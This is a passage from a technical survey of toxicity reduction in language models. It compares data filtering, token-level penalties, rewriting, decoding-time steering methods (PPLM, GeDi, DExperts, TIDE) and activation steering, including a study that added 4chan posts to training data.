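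Perspective's bias is a likely cause, since it scores 27.9 percent of the AAE tweets above 0.5 but only 15.4 percent of the WAE tweets. The same bias affects the toxicity scores of the models' output. When the team used the tweets as prompts, the strictly filtered model had a toxicity probability of 0.22 after AAE tweets and 0.14 after WAE tweets. Human raters found no clear difference between the two sets of output, although with 100 texts per group they could have missed a small one.

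### How loss can hide a biased filter

These gaps in loss may understate the problem. Welbl and colleagues prove that even an extremely biased output filter can raise the loss only slightly.

Take a filter that draws a text x from the model and accepts it with probability c(x). For texts the classifier approves, c(x) is 1. For all others it is a small number ε, the minimum acceptance rate, which prevents the filter from drawing forever when nothing passes. After a rejection, the filter draws again. The probability of producing x is then

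P′(x) = P(x) × c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate over everything the model writes. Z is at most 1, so dividing by it cannot make the result smaller. And c(x) is never below ε. Therefore

P′(x) ≥ ε × P(x)

For a text of n tokens, taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by −n turns the probabilities into losses:

new loss ≤ old loss − (1/n) ln ε

With ε = 0.01 and texts of 100 tokens, the last term adds 4.605/100, or 0.046.

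If 5 percent of a model's texts are about actresses and the classifier rejects all of them, setting ε to 0.01 cuts their share to about 0.05 percent, so the subject almost disappears from the output. Yet the loss on a 100-token text about an actress rises by at most 0.046, much less than the 0.17 that the strictest training filter added on clean pages. The increase is small because the penalty applies once per text and the loss is averaged over all the tokens. Even if ε were one in a hundred million, the loss would rise by at most 0.18.

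The proof covers only output filters, but the same concern applies to training data. A model that perfectly imitated the accepted texts would have the same small increase in loss and the same blind spot. So although a large gap in loss is good evidence of bias, a small gap doesn't show that a filter is fair. Checking for fairness requires looking at what the model writes or what the filter deletes.

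### Question answering and toxicity detection

LAMBADA is a narrow test, and filtering might do less harm to more practical skills. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. They then fine-tuned the models on question answering and on detecting toxic text. For the toxicity experiments they started from a version of C4 without the blocklist and deleted documents above five Perspective thresholds:

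| Documents removed | Data kept | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic documents (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7% |

The thresholds here aren't comparable to DeepMind's. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24 percent of this data, while Welbl's team found only 0.6 percent of C4 above that score. The missing blocklist probably explains part of the difference, since the pages it would have removed make up a fifth of the text.

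Longpre and colleagues caution that the models may have done worse simply because they had less data, but their experiments suggest that what a filter removes also matters. A quality filter, which kept pages resembling Wikipedia and books, left 73 percent of the data and improved question answering by 1.2 percent. The toxicity filter that left 76 percent made question answering 2 percent worse.

Documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. In the Pile, a second corpus the team studied, the books were the most toxic part, yet their quality scores were above average. When the researchers left the books out, the model produced less toxic text but did 2.7 percent worse on question answering. The quality filter made models more useful but also more toxic.

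Filtering also made the models worse at recognizing abuse, which matters because content moderators use language models for this. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data did worst. On every test set, the best detector was the model trained on data with the least toxic pages removed. Welbl and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect. A toxicity classifier built on their strictly filtered model scored 0.73 on F1 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses), compared with 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered model. Other researchers have since deliberately added toxic pages to training data.

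### Penalizing tokens instead of deleting pages

Deleting a whole page over one bad sentence wastes the rest of the page. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, therefore look for the individual tokens that make a model toxic and train the model not to predict them.

They find these tokens with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Deleting the documents with the most influence on toxic output worked badly. Deleting up to 10 percent of the data reduced toxicity by at most a tenth, and deleting half reduced it by a third but raised perplexity by 21 percent. Many high-scoring documents contained mostly punctuation and common words like "the", which help the model with any text, toxic or not.

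IF-Guide corrects for this by subtracting the influence on harmless completions, and it scores each token separately:

score = (g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ log P(token)

The last factor is the change in the model's parameters that would make this training token more likely. The first factor is the change that would make toxic completions more likely, minus the change that would make harmless completions more likely. H describes how sharply the loss responds to changes in different parameters and corrects for differences in scale. A high score means that learning the token would push the model toward toxic completions more than harmless ones.

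The method then selects high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbors, starting with the documents where they are densest, up to 2 percent of the corpus. In training, the loss for those tokens has its sign reversed:

loss = −Σ log P(ordinary tokens) + Σ log P(selected tokens)

Training raises the probability of ordinary tokens and lowers the probability of selected ones. The selected tokens stay in the text, so the model still uses them as context for predicting the words that follow.

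Coalson and colleagues trained small models on one billion tokens of OpenWebText. These are the results for one with a billion parameters, on a mixture of toxic and non-toxic prompts:

| Method | Toxicity probability | Toxicity probability, implicit-toxicity classifier | Perplexity on web text | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 0.563 | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Deleting text with listed words | 0.448 | 0.455 | 18.48 | 49.8% |
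| Deleting text a classifier calls toxic | 0.357 | 0.410 | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 0.230 | 22.22 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than deletion did, but it also reduced fluency more. The deletion filters barely hurt performance here, probably in part because the team replaced the deleted text with clean text, which kept the amount of training data the same. The team also measured perplexity and LAMBADA accuracy only on non-toxic passages, so the table leaves out the kind of text on which DeepMind's filtered models did worst.

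The ninefold reduction in the first column also somewhat overstates the method's effect, because it was measured with Detoxify, the same classifier used to select the examples of toxic text that guided the method. When measured with a different classifier, designed to detect veiled insults and stereotypes, the reduction was about 2.4-fold, which was still better than any other method in the table.

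Computing the scores takes a lot of processor time. A billion tokens took 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or 7.5 hours with a much smaller model in place of the real one. At the faster rate, C4 would take about 1,200 hours, which a large lab could easily supply. The penalty also worked in extra training after ordinary pretraining, which may be the more practical way to use it. Perplexity then rose by at most 0.5 percent, while expected maximum toxicity fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier value.

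Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found evidence for filtering tokens rather than whole documents when they tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving knowledge of biology. At the same loss on medical text, models trained without the medical tokens were better at biology than those trained without whole medical documents. Token filtering also became more effective as models got larger. Toxicity may be harder to isolate this way than medicine, because an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words.

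### Rewriting toxic text

Rewriting is another way to remove abuse from a page while keeping its information. *Detoxification for LLM* describes a system in which a model from Alibaba's Qwen family rewrites hate speech, guided by a small second model trained on the same hate speech. At each step, the system lowers the logits of tokens to which the second model assigns a much higher probability than the rewriting model does. It produces several versions of each text and keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to the original.

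The warning signal accounts for most of the drop in toxicity. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on the rewritten texts and tested it on prompts about social groups. Fine-tuning on texts from a model that was only instructed to rewrite politely lowered the toxicity probability from 0.54 to 0.48. Adding the warning signal lowered it to 0.26, and the full system lowered it to 0.18. The fine-tuned model's writing became much more repetitive, with distinct-2 falling from 0.43 to 0.22, probably because it was fine-tuned on a single narrow kind of text. The rewritten texts themselves were no less varied than the originals. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer rewrote the toxic part of a whole pretraining corpus.

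Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) worked at that scale in *Safety Pretraining*. Language models rated web pages for harm, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrote the unsafe ones as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain the danger, producing more than 100 billion tokens. The researchers also turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and inserted warning tags into unsafe text, much as Korbak and colleagues had done. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way complied with 8.4 percent of harmful requests, compared with 38.8 percent for ordinary training, though it also refused somewhat more harmless ones. These figures measure responses to dangerous requests rather than insults, and they reflect the combined effect of all the changes.

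One of their examples shows that a rewriting model can lose facts or make them up. The original page is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old picture. The opening omits the town and the year, and it describes the victims hanging from trees, which is not in the caption. Nobody can check every rewritten fact for such errors across 100 billion tokens.

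Members of the same group later compared this approach with plain deletion in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained one model only on pages rated safe, and others on those pages plus the rewritten pages and refusals, added either from the start or after 20 or 60 percent of training. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe pages was the most likely to comply with harmful requests. The other models had also practiced refusing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deletion. Still, a model that has never read about a danger may not learn to treat requests involving it differently from other requests.

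### What developers do with toxic pages now

Few developers of large corpora use these newer methods. According to Sam and colleagues, most pretraining still relies on simple rules that remove particular web addresses or explicit profanity, and these rules catch only a small amount of harmful text.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a typical first step, which removes pages from 4.6 million blocklisted domains, and pages whose addresses contain too many suspicious words, before examining any text. This takes little computation, and unlike C4's filter, it doesn't delete a medical article for containing the word "sex". But it can't remove an abusive comment thread on an ordinary newspaper's site. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes even longer lists, one with 13 million domains, and warns that lists of domains and keywords can remove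 a great deal of usable data.

Maini and colleagues note that modern corpora still rely on a toxicity classifier from 2019, and that harmful text remains in FineWeb, a widely used open corpus, despite its filters. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) proposes a classifier that separates harmful pages from pages that merely discuss a harmful topic. The paper labels three million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb to train it. Most of the classifier's false alarms were still pages that report on harm, such as news, so a developer who deleted everything it flagged would lose some text that explains why the harm is wrong.

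Developers of new models have not necessarily made much more progress. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described automated filters for sexual and similar content and for personal data, but left detectors for individual kinds of harm to future versions.

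## Steering word choice during generation: PPLM, GeDi and DExperts

Filtering a corpus means training a model again from the start, which few organizations can afford. Between 2019 and 2021, three teams published methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged and adjust its word choice during generation. All three use versions of the formula for controlled generation, which multiplies the base model's probability for each token by an estimate of how likely the finished text is to be non-toxic. PPLM gets this estimate from a small classifier, GeDi from a second language model, and DExperts from the difference between the predictions of two further models.

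### PPLM: changing the stored states

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, made use of the way models like GPT-2 remember a text. For every earlier token, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Later predictions depend on the earlier text only through this store, so changing the stored numbers has much the same effect as changing what the text meant. For each new token, PPLM works as follows:

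1. The model reads the text so far and computes its next-token probabilities. A small classifier uses the model's internal states to estimate the probability that the passage is non-toxic.
2. An algorithm works backward through the model to find the gradient, the direction of change in the stored numbers that raises this estimate fastest. It moves the numbers a short distance in that direction. In the detoxification experiments, it did this ten times per token.
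3. The model computes its next-token probabilities again from the altered store and draws a token.

As a formula, each of the ten moves is

ΔH ← ΔH + s × g / ‖g‖

where ΔH is the total change to the store so far, g is the gradient of log P(non-toxic), and s is the step size. Dividing g by its own length, ‖g‖, means that s alone determines how far the numbers move.

With nothing to hold them back, these steps soon lead to nonsense that happens to satisfy the classifier. PPLM therefore adds a penalty to the gradient. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. PPLM also blends the two sets of probabilities before it draws a token:

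P_final ∝ P_altered^0.9 × P_original^0.1

Blending limits the steering only weakly. If the altered store raises a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1, blending lowers it only to about 0.05 before rescaling. In a test that steered GPT-2 toward science, a large step size made the model write "experiment" over and over.

The classifier is a single layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute, so anyone with labeled examples can train one quickly. For detoxification, the team trained it on comments that people had labeled for Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective, and attached it to the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Four volunteers judged the output. The share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6 to 4.6 percent when the prompts were adversarial triggers, which are strings that other researchers had optimized to make GPT-2 write racist text. With ordinary one-word prompts, the share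 fell from 10 to 6 percent for "Asians" and from 12 to 4 percent for "Jews", but rose from 8 to 10 percent for "Blacks". The method may have worked better against triggers because they are tuned to the unaltered model, so even a modest change to the internal states may stop them from working.

When Dathathri's team used PPLM to steer GPT-2 for sentiment, annotators rated the fluency of the texts at 2.79 out of 5, down from 3.54 for plain GPT-2. Perplexity stayed at about 42, so it did not reflect this drop.

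The same experiment also tested a simpler method, drawing ten texts from plain GPT-2 and keeping the one the classifier scored highest. This raised the share of texts with the intended sentiment from 19 to 42 percent, slightly above the 40 percent PPLM reached with a single draw. Combining the two methods reached 74 percent, with a fluency of 3.29. The detoxification runs used PPLM with a single draw.

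### GeDi: scoring every candidate at once

Working backward through a large model ten times for each token is slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoided this by using a smaller language model as the classifier. They fine-tuned the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on Jigsaw's labeled comments, with a control code in front of each comment to mark it as toxic or non-toxic. This guide model can then give any text two probabilities, one under each code. If both kinds of text are equally common to begin with, Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that the text is non-toxic:

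P(non-toxic | X) = P(X | non-toxic) / [P(X | non-toxic) + P(X | toxic)]

Suppose the text so far is neutral and the guide gives "moron" a probability of 0.001 under the non-toxic code and 0.02 under the toxic code. The score for "moron" is then 0.001/0.021, or about 0.05. If "teacher" has a probability of 0.01 under both codes, its score is 0.5.

This is fast because a language model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens in one pass. The guide can therefore score the whole vocabulary in two passes, one per code, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 candidate tokens.

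Comparing two codes also cancels out what toxic and non-toxic comments have in common, such as their subjects and informal style. Krause and colleagues showed this with a guide trained on movie reviews. When the guide itself wrote positive continuations of book passages, more than half read like movie reviews, compared with 2 percent when it only steered GPT-2 XL.

GeDi then combines the score with the base model's probability:

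P_new(token) ∝ P_base(token) × P(non-toxic | text with this token)^ω

The strength parameter ω was 30, which magnifies small differences in score. A token that scores 0.9 becomes 17 times less likely relative to one that scores 0.99, because (0.99/0.9)³⁰ is about 17. GeDi averages the guide's evidence over the length of the text, so a single word affects the score less as the text grows. This may be why it needs such a large exponent. GeDi also removes most of the low-scoring tokens altogether.

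Human raters judged 100 texts from each model. On a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), GPT-2 XL averaged 1.45 on its own and 1.17 when steered by GeDi. Steering also raised the rating for language quality from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4. Because the model always chose the most likely token and wrote only one text per prompt, the test could not show whether GeDi makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike, or what happens when the model draws tokens at random, as it does in most of the later experiments.

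### DExperts: subtracting a toxic model

*DExperts* describes a method that works directly on the logits. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They fine-tuned another, the anti-expert, on 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. At each step, the base model, the expert and the anti-expert all read the same text, and the method combines their logits:

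new logits = z_base + α × (z_expert − z_anti-expert)

DExperts multiplies the base model's probability for each token by (P_expert / P_anti-expert)^α, then rescales the results to add up to one. The main experiments used a strength of α = 2.

For example, a model with a three-word vocabulary might have to continue "My boss is a". Its base logits are 2 for "jerk" and 1 and 0 for the other two words. The model converts these to probabilities by raising e to each logit, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each result by their sum, 11.11. "Jerk" therefore has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 66.5 percent.

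| Word | Base logit | Base probability | Expert minus anti-expert | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jerk | 2 | 66.5% | −1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 9.0% |
| lawyer | 1 | 24.5% | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 24.5% |
| friend | 0 | 9.0% | +1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 66.5% |

"Jerk" and "friend" have swapped places. With a strength of 1, all three logits would equal 1, so each word would have a probability of one third.

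In practice, DExperts first limits the candidates to the base model's nucleus, usually with a threshold of 90 percent, to keep the text fluent. "Jerk" and "lawyer" together have 91 percent, so "friend" drops out before the adjustment. The adjusted logits of the two remaining words are 0 and 1, which gives "jerk" 27 percent and "lawyer" 73 percent. The limit prevents the expert from bringing in words that make no sense in context, but it also restricts the method to words that were already likely under the base model, so the output will be rude if all of those words are rude.

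Because the expert and anti-expert use the whole context, they can penalize words that no blocklist would contain. The paper's example is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The anti-expert, trained on toxic comments, gives "her" a higher probability than "his", so subtracting its scores makes "her" less likely here without affecting the word elsewhere.

The guides can be small and quick to train. Three minutes of fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments was enough to reduce toxicity to about GeDi's level. DExperts also cut GPT-3 Ada's toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111, even though OpenAI's API provided only the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens. The base model and its guides must share a vocabulary, because otherwise their logits refer to different tokens.

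### What each method costs

The DExperts team compared the methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection, though PPLM ran on only 1,000 of them. The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and every method used nucleus sampling to draw 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The comparison included DAPT, which is further pretraining on the least toxic web pages, as in Gehman's study.

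| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 25.39 |
| Expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 | not reported |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.094 |
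| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.334 |

DExperts cut the toxicity probability by about three quarters, with nearly the same perplexity as DAPT. GeDi also made the output much less toxic, but it more than doubled the perplexity. The exponent of 30 probably accounts for much of the increase, since it can force GPT-2 to choose words that fit poorly. GeDi also used its recommended penalty on repeated words, which may have raised perplexity further and would explain why GeDi has the highest distinct-1.

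Diversity barely changed except when the anti-expert was used without the expert. In that version the base model replaces the expert, so the method subtracts the toxic model from a model of general web text. Those two models also differ in everything else that distinguishes online comments from other web pages, so the method penalizes harmless features of comments along with the abuse. An expert trained on non-toxic comments cancels out most of this effect. When used alone to generate text, the expert was a poor substitute for the base model, with a toxicity probability of 0.464 and less fluent output.

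Guides of 124 million parameters detoxified the output as well as guides of 774 million and took about half as long, but the text was somewhat less fluent. Guides of either size add a fixed amount of computation per token, so they slow down a large base model proportionally less. In this comparison GeDi tripled the time per text, but Krause and colleagues measured an increase of only about 60 percent on GPT-2 XL, which is twice as large as GPT-2 Large. PPLM took 270 times as long as the plain model here and about 50 times as long in Krause and colleagues' tests.

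Human raters also compared pairs of texts for 120 of the prompts. They picked DExperts as less toxic more often than each of the four alternatives (plain GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi) and found it as fluent as plain GPT-2. Its lead over plain GPT-2 on toxicity was only 10 percent. The larger drop in the table, from 0.520 to 0.128, is in the chance of at least one toxic text among 25. For a single text, the equal-risk calculation gives 2.9 percent for plain GPT-2 and 0.5 percent for DExperts, so most pairs would have contained two harmless texts.

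The human ratings matter because the guide models were trained on Jigsaw's comments and the results were scored with Jigsaw's Perspective. The guide models and Perspective may share errors, including the bias against African-American English, so the guide models may suppress that dialect along with insults.

All these prompts were non-toxic, so the comparison shows little about how the methods handle prompts that are very likely to lead to abuse. The team's sentiment experiments give some idea. On prompts that had led GPT-2 to 25 negative continuations out of 25, 36 percent of continuations were positive with DExperts, 27 percent with GeDi and 9 percent with PPLM.

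### Why PPLM did worse than before

PPLM had almost no effect in this comparison, although it had done well in Gehman's study. The results differ partly because Gehman's team drew fewer samples from PPLM than from the other methods and limited it to a narrower choice of tokens, whereas the DExperts team sampled from every method in the same way.

The DExperts team also used a different model. Dathathri and colleagues had designed PPLM for a version of GPT-2 less than half as large, so the team had to retrain the classifier and find new settings. Because each run took so long, they chose those settings on just 20 prompts. Their step size of 0.20 was ten times the one in the original detoxification experiments, so steps that were too small are unlikely to explain the result. A longer search might still have found better settings. The comparison shows that PPLM is hard to move to a new model,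 which is a serious drawback for a method meant to work with any model.

### Toxicity that no single word carries

GeDi and DExperts compare the candidates for one position at a time, but they can sometimes act before an insult appears. If many insulting comments begin with "No offense, but", a guide trained on toxic comments gives those words a higher probability, and either method can penalize them. However, the guides reflect how commenters tend to continue a sentence, which may differ from how the base model will continue it. Some insults also begin the same way as friendly sentences.

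Suppose a model continues "Nobody would notice if" with either "you" or "it", each with 50 percent probability, and the expert and anti-expert agree about both words. After "it", every likely ending is harmless. After "you", the only likely endings are "left" and "disappeared", and for both, the expert's logit is 1 lower than the anti-expert's. With a strength of 2, DExperts subtracts 2 from both logits. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they don't change, and half of the sentences are still cruel.

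Applying the same penalty to whole sentences would multiply the probability of each cruel sentence by e⁻², or 0.135. After rescaling, the share of cruel sentences would fall from 50 to 12 percent, because the model would generate "you" less often. A per-token penalty can't do this unless the guides already score "you" as likely to lead to a cruel sentence.

Krause and colleagues found that their guide sometimes made GPT-2 stop mid-sentence. They suspected this happened because a text can still turn toxic until it ends, so the safest next token is often the one that ends it. They fixed this by raising the guide's starting probability that a text is non-toxic from 50 percent to about 88 percent. That raised every token's score, so to keep toxic words out, they also had to raise the cutoff below which tokens were removed.

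PPLM looks ahead even less, since it accounts only for the effect of the next token. Weng and colleagues' TRACE addresses this by using a simpler model to predict likely continuations. Another solution is to score the whole text once the model has finished it, as DeepMind's output filter did.

### Detoxification without gradients or training

Saglam and Kalogerias's 2026 method, TIDE, also scores finished continuations, but it uses the scores to adjust the prompt's embeddings. These are the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens when they enter the model, with 1,280 numbers per token in GPT-2 Large. TIDE needs no guide model, no training and no gradients from inside the model.

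Nobody can compute directly how a small change in these numbers would affect toxicity, because the score comes from an outside service that reads only the finished text. TIDE estimates the effect by trial and error:

1. The model writes a continuation, and Perspective scores it.
2. TIDE makes several copies of the prompt's embeddings (8 for GPT-2 Large) and adds different random noise to each. The model writes a continuation from every copy, and Perspective scores those as well.
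3. TIDE combines the changes in score into an estimated gradient and moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction, toward lower toxicity.
4. It repeats this until a continuation scores below 0.5, for at most ten rounds.

If X stands for the embeddings, Φ(X) for the toxicity of the resulting continuation, Uᵢ for the random noise and μ for its scale, the estimated gradient over N copies is

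g = (1/N) × Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

Suppose the original continuation scores 0.8. Adding noise U₁ lowers the score to 0.6, and adding noise U₂ raises it to 0.9. The bracket is −0.2/μ for U₁ and +0.1/μ for U₂, so moving against g shifts the embeddings toward U₁ and, half as far, away from U₂. Eight random directions out of many thousands give only a rough estimate, but it is apparently good enough, because GPT-2 Large needed just over three rounds on average for provocative prompts.

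A limit on the angle between the new and old embeddings keeps them close. Converting the altered embeddings back into tokens recovered the original prompt every time. The model therefore responds to changes in the embeddings that are too small to change any token.

### The older methods on the same test

Saglam and Kalogerias compared TIDE with earlier methods on GPT-2 Large, using the 1,199 most provocative prompts and three continuations of each. Two of the other methods, RAD and SASA, are newer than DExperts. RAD (2023) raises or lowers the logits of the most likely tokens according to a separate model that scores the text so far. SASA, introduced in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024), needs no separate model. It finds a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in the base model's internal states and favors tokens that lead to the non-toxic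 side. DeStein uses activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal states.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| SASA, strength 100 | 0.579 | 0.621 | 4.20 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD, strength 50 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 7.21 |
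| DeStein | 0.116 | 0.062 | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.53 |

DExperts barely helps here, although it did best in its own paper's comparison. The prompts are harder, but the lower temperature is probably a bigger reason. The model divides its logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, and the temperature was 0.1 in this test, compared with 1 in the earlier one. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies every logit by ten, so in the three-word example the base logits become 20, 10 and 0, and the probability of "jerk" rises from 66.5 to more than 99.99 percent. If DExperts then limits the candidates to the base model's nucleus, "jerk" is the only one left and no adjustment can remove it.

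Saglam and Kalogerias similarly attribute SASA's failure to adjustments that are too small to overcome such lopsided probabilities. Ko and colleagues had reported that SASA beat RAD on the most provocative prompts, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.426 against 0.481 at similar perplexity. When Saglam and Kalogerias raised the temperature to 1, SASA did work on GPT-2 Large, lowering expected maximum toxicity from 0.912 to 0.448, but RAD reached 0.366 with slightly better perplexity. The ranking of steering methods therefore depends on the model and sampling settings.

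TIDE's toxicity probability of 0.003 comes from a test in which Perspective both guided generation and scored the output. When Detoxify scored the output, and the methods were compared at the closest available perplexity, TIDE's expected maximum toxicity was only slightly lower than RAD's on GPT-2 Large (0.114 against 0.121) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.123 against 0.127). The difference was large on Qwen3-4B (0.091 against 0.237), because RAD could match TIDE's perplexity on that model only at a very low steering strength.

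Even by Perspective's scores, 6 percent of the provocative prompts still led Llama 3.1 8B to write a toxic continuation with TIDE, compared with 62 percent without it. TIDE was also slower than RAD on this model, averaging 9 seconds per prompt against 1 second. Half of the prompts took 3.25 seconds or less, but a few took much longer and raised the average.

However, TIDE is easy to adapt to a new model. The researchers tested GeDi, DExperts and DeStein only on GPT-2, because those methods were built around it and would have needed new guides or other components for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. TIDE needed only new values for settings such as the step size and the amount of noise.

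A simpler method might do as well at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 1, a single continuation gives little information about a prompt, so TIDE averaged the scores of eight continuations for the original embeddings and for each noisy copy. This required 72 continuations per round and about 97 per prompt on Qwen3-4B. TIDE reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25 from 64 percent to zero.

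But 64 percent over 25 texts could mean that as few as 4 percent of single texts are toxic, so most texts from the untreated model would probably pass on the first draw. Drawing again whenever Perspective rejects a text might therefore achieve much the same result with far fewer continuations. Saglam and Kalogerias did not include this method in their comparison. It also works with a commercial service that accepts and returns only text, while TIDE needs access to the model's embeddings.

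## Adding 4chan posts to the training data and steering hidden states

Some steering methods, such as PPLM, change a model's internal states. They work best if those states clearly separate toxic text from harmless text, because changing one then barely affects the other. Developers may therefore have a reason to keep toxic pages in the training data, since a model trained on plenty of abuse may represent it more distinctly and so be easier to steer away from it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions, to an otherwise clean corpus. The posts made the model more toxic by default but also easier to detoxify. How much easier depends on the test and on how much fluency a developer will give up.

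### Meta's reasons for keeping toxic pages

Meta had already left toxic pages in its training data for other reasons. *Llama 2* (2023) argues that a base model trained on unfiltered text can do well on more tasks, including hate speech detection, and that filtering could accidentally exclude some demographic groups. The experiments with filtered versions of C4 support both arguments.

Light filtering probably made Llama 2 more toxic. The researchers suspected it was why Llama 2 did no better than other models on toxicity tests. The base models with 13 and 70 billion parameters were also more toxic than their predecessors, which the researchers thought might come from the larger corpus or a different mix of sources. They told developers to add safety measures before deploying the base models.

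Meta argued for accepting a more toxic base model to get a more capable one. Li's team made the stronger claim that toxic training data can make the finished model less toxic.

### Inference-time intervention

The main steering method in the 4chan experiment comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), in which Li and other researchers used it to make a model's answers more truthful. It acts on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olmo-1B, the model in the 4chan experiment, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 in total, and each head outputs a list of numbers. For toxicity, the method works as follows:

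1. Researchers run toxic and non-toxic texts through the model and record the output of every head.
2. For each head, they train a probe, a simple linear classifier that uses only that head's output to predict whether the text is toxic.
3. They rank the heads by the accuracy of their probes on texts left out of the training, and select the best. Li's team selected 30.
4. While the model generates text, they shift the output of each selected head in the non-toxic direction and leave the other heads alone.

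As a formula, the shift is

z ← z + α × σ × v

where z is the head's output, v is the direction from toxic to non-toxic, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α is the strength.

Suppose a head's outputs average +1 on the toxic side for toxic texts and −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A strength of 2 moves a typical toxic text from +1 to −1, the average for harmless texts. But it also moves a typical harmless text from −1 to −3, a value that later layers may never have received in training. The method makes the same shift at every token, whether or not the text is toxic.

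### Why rare features are harder to steer

A model has to represent far more features than its internal states have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Li and colleagues measure a feature's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

The vectors v have length 1, so the result is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it points the same way as one of them or the opposite way. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, moving a state 10 units along the toxicity direction also moves it 8 units along the direction of another feature, compared with 3 units if the entanglement is 0.3.

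The team expected rare features to be more entangled and tested this on a tiny model with only four dimensions. The training data came from three artificial sources with four sequences each, so the model had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Even the best possible arrangement leaves some features with an entanglement of at least

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

In practice, common features had an entanglement of about 0.8. Features from a source with much less data than the others were more entangled, but their entanglement fell toward that level as the team added more data from the source. In a space this small, moving one feature away from the rest can push the others closer together, so representing toxicity more clearly could make another feature harder to separate.

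### The 4chan models

For the main experiment, the team trained Olmo-1B from scratch on C4 and posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. The posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the data, in steps of 5 percentage points. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so models with more 4chan data also trained on more text overall, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The team trained each version twice.

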